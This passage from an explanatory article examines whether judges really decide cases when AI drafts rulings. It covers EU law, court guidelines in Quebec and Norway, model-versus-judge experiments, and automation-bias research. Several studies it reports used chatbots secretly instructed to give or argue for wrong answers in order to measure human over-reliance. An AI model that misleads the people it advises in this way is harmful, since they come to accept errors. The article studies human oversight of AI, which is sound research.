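Compliance with Article 14 of the AI Act may not settle whether a person made the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether a loan decision depended decisively on an automated score, even if a person could decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can count as automated even when everyone has met their duties under the AI Act. By the same reasoning,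 a judge who could have changed a draft but didn't would have a weak answer to the charge that the draft determined the outcome.

Laux and Ruschemeier recommend that the technical standards for the Act refer to current research on automation bias. They suggest that the "gold standard" could be to test each oversight arrangement for the bias, but they doubt that regulators will want to require something so expensive for every high-risk system. Green had asked for a similar test.

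### Rules that keep AI out of the reasoning

Some institutions would rather not depend on review for the central parts of a ruling. Quebec's four levels of court adopted common guidelines on 31 August 2026. In a joint statement in the courts' *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), the chief judges declared that generative AI cannot do the work of judging, "even in part". *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026) presents the guidelines as a response to a Quebec ruling that cited invented cases.

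The Quebec courts' *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* advise judges not to use generative AI for legal reasoning, analysing facts, assessing evidence or credibility, determining the outcome, or drafting any part of the analysis or reasons. Some of the wording is firm, but the guidelines are recommendations and do not bind judges.

Under the guidelines, judges may use AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written. Lee takes this to cover text that a judge "has already reasoned out", but the guidelines expressly exclude draft judgments. Under the guidelines, judges should also not give an AI tool draft judgments or notes on a pending case, for confidentiality. Quebec's courts do not yet have a secure tool of their own, and the guidelines are due for regular revision, so this exclusion might be dropped once the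 courts have such a tool.

The guidelines allow AI to produce chronologies from facts the judge has already identified, and strictly descriptive summaries of testimony or documents. The judge must check these against the source. Quebec's courts distinguish "descriptive selection", which reports what someone said or wrote and in what order, from "normative selection", which determines what is relevant or credible and belongs to the judge alone. This distinction is hard to apply in practice. A two-page summary of a day's testimony leaves out most of what the witness said, so producing it means treating some of the testimony as less important.

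The guidelines give anchoring more attention than Article 14 does, listing it among the risks that judges should be able to recognise. A checklist in the annex includes questions on whether judges formed their own analysis before consulting the tool, kept a record of it, and avoided using generated text as the starting point for their analysis or reasons. Under the checklist, a judge who answers no or is unsure should not use the tool. Following it would in effect require judges to decide before consulting the tool, but the checklist is optional.

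Norway's national courts administration has published draft guidance that would let judges use AI to draft summaries of the facts, check consistency, improve language and create templates from earlier cases. Gräsberg (2026), in *Norska advokatsamfundet om AI*, reports that the Norwegian bar association objected in its October consultation response. The association says AI should not weigh evidence, apply the law or give reasons for the result, and it wants mandatory checks and clear traceability requirements. It would accept AI for language, structure and proofreading once the judge has finished writing the text.

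The association is particularly worried about automation bias. It says that a well-written and apparently balanced draft can set the premises for the analysis that follows, even if the judge meant to use AI only as a tool. That effect is closer to anchoring, since it could happen to a judge who checks every sentence and finds no mistake. It is also why the association cares so much about the order of work, since AI that polishes a judge's finished text leaves the judge's premises in place, while AI that drafts from the case file supplies its own.

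Former judges have also objected. John Kralik, who spent sixteen years on the Los Angeles County Superior Court, was retired when he read in March 2026 that an AI pilot was helping judges write rulings. He writes in the Daily Journal that he had thought there would be more time before computers replaced judges and law clerks. In *Keep humans on the bench*, Kralik (2026) weighs the push for efficiency against judicial independence, transparency and the role of human judgment.

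### Overrides and overworked courts

Judges depart from risk scores more often than they would if their review were a formality. Green notes that judges across the United States "regularly deviate" from algorithmic advice, often to detain defendants whom the tool had recommended for release. He considers most of these overrides harmful, and he may well be right, but a judge who overrides for bad reasons is still exercising control. His evidence is therefore much stronger support for the claim that human review often fails to improve decisions than for the claim that reviewers stop deciding.

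Critics can reply that a score is much easier to reject than a draft. A judge may only have to make a different order to depart from a risk score. Rejecting the draft in the contract dispute means writing a new ruling, which takes two hours, while checking and editing the draft takes 40 minutes. A mildly unconvinced judge might detain a defendant despite a score that favors release, but sign the draft ruling. The record on risk scores may therefore make judges look more independent than they would be with AI drafts. However, a high acceptance rate for drafts would not prove the critics right, because judges should accept good drafts.

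If a judge with a huge caseload already signs clerks' drafts or a party's proposed order after a quick look, review was a formality before AI arrived. Lee, who supports the Quebec guidelines, describes Canadian courts as short of judges and staff, and calls the guidelines "a professional restraint applied to a workload problem". AI drafts in such an overworked court should be compared with the rushed rulings it issues now, and a draft that sets out both sides' arguments could be better than an order written by the winning party's lawyer.

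This objection is strong against anyone who compares AI drafts with an ideal judge with unlimited time, but it does less to show that the drafts are safe. Until now, someone had to write each ruling, and the time this took limited how many a court could issue, however little the judge read. AI drafts remove most of that limit. If a court uses them to clear its backlog without hiring more judges, it could issue many more rulings that a judge has barely read.

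## The view that judges should follow good machine advice more often

A smaller group treats the judge as the likely source of error and the AI draft as the safeguard, the reverse of what supporters and critics of AI drafting usually assume. If a model applies the law more accurately than the judge, they reason, a judge who accepts its draft has done nothing wrong, and most errors come from overrides. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) describes a loose group of scholars, lawyers and judges who have asked language models to settle questions of interpretation from real cases. A few of them would let a model decide the whole case and write the opinion. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein think models are not yet fit for judges' chambers.

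### When it makes sense to defer

In the invented set of 1,000 cases, 50 drafts were wrong, while judges working unaided made 80 errors. If each case has only two possible outcomes, the draft and the judge's own view conflict in 110 cases. The judge is wrong in 70 of these and the draft in 40. A judge who knows only that they disagree with the draft should therefore expect the draft to be right about 64% of the time.

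The careful reviewer in that example did better than both the drafts and the unaided judges because three-quarters of their overrides corrected a bad draft. An override is worth making when the judge's reason for it makes the draft more likely to be wrong than right. A court stamp that contradicts the draft's filing date is clearly such a reason, but a general feeling that the claimant deserves more may not be, if such feelings have misled the judge more often than the model has erred.

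The view also depends on what people want from judges. Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* lists qualities including fidelity to the law, even when the judge dislikes the result, and the discipline to set sympathy aside. Two experiments have compared language models with federal judges on these two qualities.

### Models and federal judges on the same cases

The legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn asked 31 US federal judges to decide a simulated appeal based on a real war crimes case. A military commander had supported an army that committed atrocities, and the question was whether the law required his aid to be "specifically directed" at the crimes. Some judges received a precedent that supported his conviction and others received one that supported reversing it. The researchers also varied the commander, who either regretted the violence and later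 worked for reconciliation or had publicly ridiculed the tribunal. They later gave the same test to 91 law students.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o each of the four versions of the case 25 times. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction.

| | Precedent for conviction | Precedent for reversal | Sympathetic defendant | Unsympathetic defendant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
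| GPT-4o | 98% | 76% | 90% | 84% |
| Judges | 65% | 86% | 56% | 93% |
| Students | 92% | 60% | 77% | 77% |

Precedent moved GPT-4o's decisions in the right direction, and the defendant's character made no significant difference. The judges, by contrast, were much harder on the unsympathetic commander. They also upheld the conviction more often when precedent pointed to reversal, though with so few judges this result could be due to chance. They had only an hour, and three of them gave reasons that supported the opposite of the decision they had recorded.

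GPT-4o still upheld three-quarters of the convictions that it should have reversed under precedent. Posner and Saran suspect that the model is biased towards upholding convictions, perhaps because most real appeals fail. The students responded to precedent more strongly than the model did. Of 14 reruns across seven models, 12 produced results closer to the students' decisions than to the judges'. But in four of the eight reruns that used full documents instead of summaries, the defendant's character made a difference, once in favour of convicting the sympathetic man.

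Because a war crimes appeal is unusual, Posner and Saran's *Silicon Formalism* (2026) also repeats a more ordinary test that 61 federal judges had taken. A woman is badly hurt in a car accident while her friend is driving, and her pain and suffering are worth $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, but Nebraska law does not. The judge must decide which state's law applies. Half of the versions use Wyoming's rule, which picks the state where the accident happened. The others use South Dakota's looser standard, which picks the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took this to mean the state where both people lived.

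GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each reached the expected answer in all 200 runs, while the judges reached it 52% of the time. Some older models did no better than the judges, with GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout both at 50%, so the result is weak evidence about a tool that a court bought two years ago.

It is less clear how much of the judges' 48% was error. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one right answer, since it lets a court weigh several connections to each state, which Wyoming's rule does not allow. Averaged across the four versions under each state's law, the judges' compliance was about 77% with the rule and 45% with the standard. The gap between the judges and the model therefore shrinks by more than half where the law is clear, but does not disappear.

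### Why Posner and Saran do not want to replace judges

Many readers of the first experiment concluded that the model was the better judge. Posner and Saran reject this because GPT-4o decided much as the law students did, so anyone who ranks it above the judges would have to rank the students above them too. Someone who believes judges should follow rules strictly could accept that ranking. Students may well be better than judges at applying an unfamiliar precedent in an hour, but that would not make them better at running a trial or deciding which witness is honest.

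Posner and Saran also question whether a good judge always follows the law as closely as possible, an approach lawyers call formalism. Legal realists reply that judges also respond to morality, policy and the consequences of a ruling, and that this sometimes saves the public from absurd or unpopular results. The car accident case gives the realists some support. The judges applied the Kansas cap 31% of the time, although under the experimenters' reading of the law it applied 46% of the time. The judges may have thought it unjust to deny a disfigured woman two-thirds of her compensation. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps on this kind of damages.

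The defence is weaker for the war crimes appeal. A commander's regret after the war has little to do with whether the law required his aid to be aimed at the crimes. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their reasons, so a losing party could not have challenged its influence. Overriding a draft for a reason the judge would not write down is hard to defend, even on realist grounds.

Posner and Saran conclude that AI has a limited role. It might decide, subject to review by human judges, low-stakes disputes in which the rules apply mechanically and people broadly agree that they should. For most other disputes, they see no objective standard for determining whether the model or the judges decided better.

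### An AI arbitrator with a human reviewer

The clearest example of a system built on this view is an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue on documents alone. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit body that administers private arbitrations, launched it in November 2025. The AI analyses the claims and drafts an award with reasons, and a human arbitrator then reviews and validates the draft.

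The human arbitrator is in the same position as the judge in the contract dispute, so a critic would expect the draft's figure to anchor the award. Someone who trusts the system could welcome that, because if its figures are usually sound, anchoring makes awards more accurate and consistent. The arbitrator's role is then to catch the exceptions, and their review improves awards only if it corrects more of them than it makes worse. This review also matters more than a judge's, because a party can challenge an arbitration award only on narrow grounds.

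People can welcome AI-written rulings without wanting judges to defer to them. The law professor Lawrence Lessig discussed AI-written judicial opinions in a December 2026 essay, *Against AI-Shaming v2: Welcome Judges!* Willison (2026), in *A quote from Lawrence Lessig*, reproduces part of his more general case against shaming people who use AI. Lessig points out there that important people have always had staff to write for them, and asks why ordinary people should not have the same privilege. A judge could accept this argument about who writes the words and still reject every outcome a model proposed, so it belongs with the comparison between AI drafts and clerks' drafts.

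### Skilled advocates and the order of the evidence

The experiments with federal judges varied the law and the facts but not the skill of the lawyers. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested the effect of the advocate's skill. They took 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed. Four language models of differing ability wrote arguments for each side, and 20 models or model settings then decided the cases. Each advocate appeared at random on either side, so each would win about half the time if the quality of the argument made no difference.

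The stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of contests on average, depending on which model was judging. Against the weakest advocate, the strongest won between 63% and over 90%. Some persuadability is healthy, since hearing the parties would be pointless if their arguments could not change the result. But Suttle told Legal Futures, in *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*, that the more persuadable a decision-maker is, the greater the advantage to whoever can pay for the best advocate.

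No human judges took this test, so it cannot show that models are easier to sway than the people they advise. Two law graduates who compared the arguments agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, which suggests that such comparisons are subjective. Neither graduate ranked GPT-4o's arguments last, although they were consistently the least persuasive to the models. The models may therefore have been responding partly to something lawyers would not count as a strength.

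A more damaging result was that swapping the order in which the two sides appeared, which should not affect a party's chances, changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials. The 58% came from a small model, GPT-5-nano on its lowest reasoning setting. It had looked like one of the hardest models to persuade, but it had apparently resisted good arguments because it could not tell them from bad ones. The large commercial models did much better, though the winner still changed in 11% to 18% of their trials.

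Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, did compare models with people. They used six simplified Polish criminal cases that researchers had already given to 120 people, among them judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers. Each case had a part that suggested guilt and a part that suggested innocence, and the task was to rate the probability of guilt from 1 to 10. With a single rating at the end, putting the incriminating part last raised the average in all three groups:

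| | Incriminating part first | Incriminating part last | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |

The older model was more sensitive to order than the people were, while the newer one was much less sensitive than they were. Bessis and colleagues stress that the bias persisted in both models. Telling GPT-5.2 to act as a legal expert or to reason carefully did not reduce the bias, and telling it to be ready to justify its answer increased the bias. But people's ratings moved more than three times as far as the newer model's, so these figures help the case for deferring to that model when the alternative is a person.

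Courts can also check a model for this problem more easily than they can check a judge. They can run the same file twice, reversing the order of the two sides' arguments the second time, whereas a judge's first reading would affect the second. If the model's answer changes, the judge has no good reason to defer to it in that case. An answer that stays the same did not depend on the order, though it may still be wrong.

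### Better outcomes and a human decision

The case for deferring to a model is strongest when a dispute has a right answer and someone has shown that the model finds it more often than judges do. The Wyoming rule meets both conditions, but the 15 split appeals do not meet the first, because experienced judges read the same law and disagreed. In the contract dispute, the question of whether the claim arrived in time has a right answer. But if the law allows any award between €40,000 and €70,000, a model cannot set the amount more accurately than the judge, though it could be more consistent from one case to the next.

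A perfect score on the car accident test does not settle whether courts owe a party a human being's judgment. Suttle and Lillis describe a long legal tradition in which the person deciding must be open to both sides' arguments and reach their own decision. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha draws on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum for an ideal of judging that requires some inherently human virtues as well as knowledge of the law, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI* (2026). Anyone who accepts such an ideal has a reason to refuse deference even if the models improve. Supporters of deference can answer that when a claimant loses because a judge overrode a correct draft, it is little comfort that a human made the decision.

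Consent removes part of the difficulty. Parties who choose the AI arbitrator have agreed to give a machine the leading role. *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)* suggests a similar pilot for courts, in which the parties could agree to an AI judge and keep the right to appeal to a human one. A defendant sued in an ordinary court has not given such consent and may not even know that the ruling began as an AI draft.

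Judges already defer to others on parts of a case. A judge who accepts a chemist's analysis of a blood sample still decides the case, because the analysis settles only one fact. But if the judge accepts a model's answer about who should win, the judge has given up that decision. Someone who believes courts owe the parties a human decision could therefore let the judge in the contract dispute rely on the model for the filing deadline but not for the damages, even if the model were better at both.

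## How readily people accept wrong advice from machines

A judge who accepted every sound draft and overrode every bad one would decide better than a judge or a model working alone, but would have to be able to tell the two kinds of draft apart. Psychologists have studied how well people do this since the 1990s, first with alarms and cockpit computers, then with diagnostic software and now with language models. In most of their experiments, they plant errors in the machine's advice and measure how often people accept them. The results range from no measurable effect of the wrong advice on very experienced readers of brain scans to almost total acceptance by pilots.

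### Students and pilots in flight simulators

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the classic early experiment. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol over a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered a red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could fail but said the instruments were always right.

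The aid handled 88 of 100 events correctly. It stayed silent on six, and on another six it gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on this research, gives the full results. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time. Only one student never followed a wrong instruction, and almost a quarter followed all six. In the terms used for AI drafts, the 41% is a rate of omission errors and the 65% is a rate of commission errors.

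In the 1999 paper, the students with the aid averaged 88.67 correct responses across all 100 events and those without it averaged 83.68, because the aid helped so much with the ordinary events. The abstract says the unaided students "out-performed" the aided ones, which is true of the events on which the aid failed. Like the aided students, the careful reviewer in the invented set of 1,000 cases made fewer errors overall but more in the cases where the draft was wrong.

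Trained pilots have also followed false computer warnings. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that the cockpit had five other indicators of a fire, but nearly all of them shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running. The pilots sincerely and correctly described good practice but had not followed it, which is a reason for caution about judges' descriptions of how they review drafts.

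These experiments are more than 25 years old. The aids were simple alarms that gave no reasons, and people had seconds to react, whereas a judge reads a draft that gives reasons and can spend an afternoon on it.

### Doctors who receive wrong suggestions

Doctors are a closer comparison to judges, since they also apply long training to individual cases and answer for the result. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. Beside each scan they saw a rating they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to make the product seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

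| | AI suggestion right | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* makes clear that the figures of about 80% are for radiologists given correct advice, though readers often take them for what radiologists achieve alone. The fall from these figures therefore includes both the harm done by a wrong suggestion and the loss of a helpful one, so it overstates how many correct readings the wrong suggestions spoiled.

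In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without, which provided the missing baseline. In some scans the AI marked an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in a blood vessel, where there was none. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 23.3% when they saw the false mark. For very experienced readers the figure was 63.3% both times. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so they don't establish that experts are immune, especially since the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

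Language models give doctors advice in sentences, as they would a judge. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them. One group received the recommendations unaltered, and the other received a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

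Reviewers who did not know which group a physician belonged to scored diagnostic reasoning at 84.9% in the group given sound recommendations and 73.3% in the group given flawed ones for three of the six cases, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound advice, it scored about 28 points lower on the other three. No group worked without AI, so this trial also cannot show how much of the difference came from over-reliance and how much from the loss of good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports an experiment that could, in which wrong AI advice pushed the accuracy of 223 health professionals well below their unaided accuracy.

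Doctors seem to have done better with real patients in at least one study. *Black Box Warning* cites research on machines that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from heart recordings. Clinicians accepted the false diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and a tenth led to unnecessary drugs. The clinicians may have been more alert than people in an experiment, or the mistakes may have been easier to see.

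The evidence is divided on whether the reasons given in an AI draft help a reviewer spot mistakes. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that a deliberately biased AI reduced clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%, and that adding explanations raised it only to 63.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, however, physicians found and corrected more of a model's errors when it explained its reasoning for a diagnosis. Reasons help most when the reader can check them against another source, which for a judge means consulting the case file.

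### Cognitive surrender to chatbots

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They distinguish it from using a tool such as a calculator, where a person hands over one task but keeps thinking about the problem. Their three experiments, with 1,372 people in total, used questions that people tend to answer quickly and wrongly. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

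Participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o as much as they liked, or not at all. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random and with equal confidence. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. People with access to it answered 71.0% correctly when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, even though they opened it only about half the time. When they consulted it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They were also more confident than people who worked alone, although half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

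The 79.8% figure overstates the harm because the planted answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves, so many of those who followed the chatbot would have been wrong anyway. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. It amounts to about 14 extra mistakes for every 100 questions.

Money and feedback together made people less likely to accept wrong advice. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they saw, while other participants rejected 20.0%. They also followed slightly more of the right answers, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

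But the motivated group also became much better at answering alone, which makes the improvement less impressive. They got 64.2% of questions right without the chatbot and 45.5% when it gave them wrong advice. Among people who had neither payment nor feedback, the figures were 42.4% and 30.7%. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 19 points in the motivated group and about 12 in the other. The unaided figures are based on one question per person, so the difference between 19 and 12 may not mean much, but wrong advice clearly still did harm when people were motivated.

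Shaw and Nave varied payment and feedback together, so their experiment cannot show which of the two mattered. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested feedback separately. Students answered 30 questions about physics, logic, probability and general facts, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer with some students and the wrong answer with others. In the third experiment, the last conversation was about a question the student had answered correctly and with great confidence. In that conversation the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer, and the table shows how many students it persuaded.

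| | Chatbot right four times before | Chatbot wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not learn the correct answer | 38% | 48% |

The students soon stopped trusting a bad adviser when they received feedback. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row made no clear difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could be chance. These students had committed to an answer before seeing the chatbot's, and nearly half still gave up a correct one.

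The chatbot had instructions to persuade, which a court's drafting tool would not have. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a bare statement of the supposed answer, the share of students who switched fell from 42% to 17%. An AI draft falls between the two, because it contains arguments for a result, but the AI doesn't respond to the judge's doubts unless the judge starts a conversation with it.

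People differ greatly in how they use the same tool. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers planted misinformation in a model's answers and recorded what 77 participants did on screen while they took a quiz, summarised an article or planned a trip. According to the summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), participants who absorbed the least misinformation first read the task carefully, then moved through the material in small steps. Those who absorbed the most skipped that first reading, pasted whole paragraphs and sometimes accepted a false statement after hesitating over it. Pasting may only be a sign of carelessness, not its cause, but a court whose drafting tool keeps logs could still look for the same habits.

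### Why people let errors through

A good record may matter mainly because it gives people no occasion to lose the trust they started with. Dratsch and colleagues made the first ten suggestions correct to earn trust, but the students whom Jones and colleagues tested trusted the chatbot highly before it had any record. They lost that trust only when they learned that it had been wrong. The students in the flight simulator followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its accuracy, thinking that about 82% of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94%.

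People also defer to machines to save effort. Skitka and her co-authors wrote that automated cues make people less likely to "put forth the cognitive effort to seek out other diagnostic information", as quoted in *Black Box Warning*. Aviation Today adds that the computer can become a kind of team member, and people generally work less hard in a team than alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that users defer more when the machine's output is harder to confirm independently. In the contract dispute, the judge would thus be most likely to defer to the draft on what the witnesses said and least likely to defer on whether a cited case exists.

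People also have limited attention. The students in the simulator had to follow a target while watching the gauges. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch a machine's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. All three conditions could apply to a judge with a full list late on a Friday if the drafting system has usually been reliable.

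In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants only 30 seconds per question. Participants who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the time limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). But when those with the time limit rejected a wrong answer, they were much less likely to find the right one. A hurried judge who distrusts a draft might likewise replace its mistake with a new one.

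Rare errors are hard to find even for someone looking for them. A judge who sees an invented case in every tenth draft learns what invented cases look like and where they tend to appear. But if only one draft in 500 has a serious fault, the judge may review drafts for a year without seeing one, and the next faulty draft will be fluent, with nothing in the text to signal the error.

### Better tools and less careful reviewers

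If people check less when a machine is usually right, a better drafting tool should lower the share of wrong drafts that judges catch, but it can still lower the number of bad rulings. The number of wrong drafts a judge signs is the total number of wrong drafts multiplied by the share the judge misses. In the invented set of 1,000 cases, 50 drafts were wrong and the careful reviewer missed 40% of them, so 20 were signed. The next table compares this with two better tools, assuming the judge checks less as the drafts improve.

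| | Original tool | Slightly better tool | Much better tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts in 1,000 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Share the judge catches | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Wrong drafts the judge signs | 20 | 24 | 8 |

With the much better tool, the judge catches only one wrong draft in five, yet signs fewer than half as many wrong drafts as before. Even a judge who stopped checking altogether would sign only ten, half the original number. The slightly better tool does harm because the loss of vigilance outweighs the gain in quality. It would be an improvement only if the judge kept catching more than half of the wrong drafts.

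Not every party benefits from the much better tool. When a case receives a bad draft, the chance that the judge will notice has fallen from 60% to 20%. The remaining bad drafts may also contain subtler errors, since a developer will probably fix the obvious ones first.

The same arithmetic affects how a court should read a planted-error test. A judge's score would drop from 60% to 20% after the court bought the much better tool, even though the court's rulings had improved. The score measures the judge's vigilance, so to find out how many bad rulings it issues, the court also needs to know how often the tool is wrong when no errors have been planted.

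### When people reject good advice

People can also trust machines too little. Shaw and Nave cite 2015 work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found that people often stop using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, which is called algorithm aversion. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore described the reverse, algorithm appreciation, in which people prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's. Results from Jones and colleagues suggest how both can be true, since their students trusted the chatbot at first and turned against it once they had proof of its errors. A judge who finds an invented case in one draft may therefore discard sound drafts for weeks.

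Many overrides make decisions worse. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people rejected an AI's advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those rejections were of correct advice. Presenting the advice in a richer form made people agree with the AI more often but no better at telling when it was right. They followed more of the correct advice (77.4% instead of 67.8%) but also rejected less of the wrong advice (35.4% instead of 43.8%).

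The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a statistical summary of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large gain, but they did worse than whichever was better alone, people or AI, by 0.23 standard deviations. Showing people the AI's explanations or its level of confidence made no significant difference.

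Whether combining people with AI helped depended largely on which was better at the task alone. Vaccaro and colleagues give two examples from a single study. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%, so the combination did worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI, which would mean that the judges who least need AI drafts are the best at reviewing them.

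If the law requires a court to keep a human judge, the court cannot use the AI alone, so the gain over people working alone is the more relevant result for it. Combinations of people and AI had performance losses on decisions, where people choose among fixed options, and did significantly better on creating content such as text and images. A draft ruling involves both kinds of task, so it is not clear which result applies. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest giving the AI only the parts of a task that it does clearly better, which in the contract dispute might mean the procedural history but not the award.

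Most of those experiments predate the spread of language models, but doctors have since neglected good advice from a language model too. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 50 US physicians in which access to a model did not significantly improve their reasoning. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who used conventional resources, so those with access could have done much better by following it more closely. They had no reliable way to know that its advice was good, just as the physicians in the Pakistani trial, who did worse by following a corrupted version, had no reliable way to know that theirs was bad.

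### From the experiments to a judge's chambers

Responsibility is the strongest reason to expect judges to do better than these participants. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, cites flight simulations in which people showed less automation bias when they were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A judge signs the ruling and may face an appeal. In another simulation, however, the machine's errors misled crews as readily as they misled individuals. A second reader in chambers, or a panel of three judges all starting from the same draft, may therefore add less protection than hoped.

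A judge also hears from both parties, whereas none of these experiments, including the mammogram study, tested reviewers who had opposing arguments to consult. A judge has this advantage only after reading the submissions themselves.

Judges get worse feedback than most study participants. Students learned to distrust a bad adviser only if they received the correct answer within moments. A judge usually discovers a mistake only if a party notices it and complains or appeals, perhaps a year after the judge signed. Checking citations gives the judge quick feedback about citations but little about what the draft left out, so a judge could come to trust a tool on omissions because its citations were accurate.

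The very experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions better in both scan experiments, and judges seem to have some of the same advantage in fields they know well. Rodriguez uses AI drafts only in areas of law he knows especially well, which fits this evidence. Corcioli, in Brazil, has a very heavy caseload and a draft available for each repetitive case, so his situation is closer to that of a radiologist working through a long list.

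We cannot use these percentages, which come from people such as students and radiologists, to predict whether a judge would sign 20%, 50% or 80% of bad drafts. Planted errors were very common in the experiments, affecting 12 of 100 events in the flight simulator, three of six cases for one group in the Pakistani trial, and every conversation for some of the students whom Jones and colleagues tested. A current model with access to a legal database would make far fewer obvious mistakes. A judge would then have fewer errors to miss, but might also be less alert because errors were rare.

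All of these tasks also had a right answer, such as the state of an engine, the rating of a scan or the price of a ball. The findings therefore apply most directly to the parts of a ruling that have a right answer too, such as a filing date or the content of a precedent. They do not show how much the draft's figure would influence the award in the contract dispute.

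## How far anchors move judges

Anchoring experiments more closely resemble setting the award in the contract dispute. Many of the participants were judges, and they had to choose a sum of money or a length of sentence with no single right answer. In most of these experiments, a number in the case papers influenced their choice, sometimes even though the judges were legally required to ignore it.

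### Why an anchor moves people

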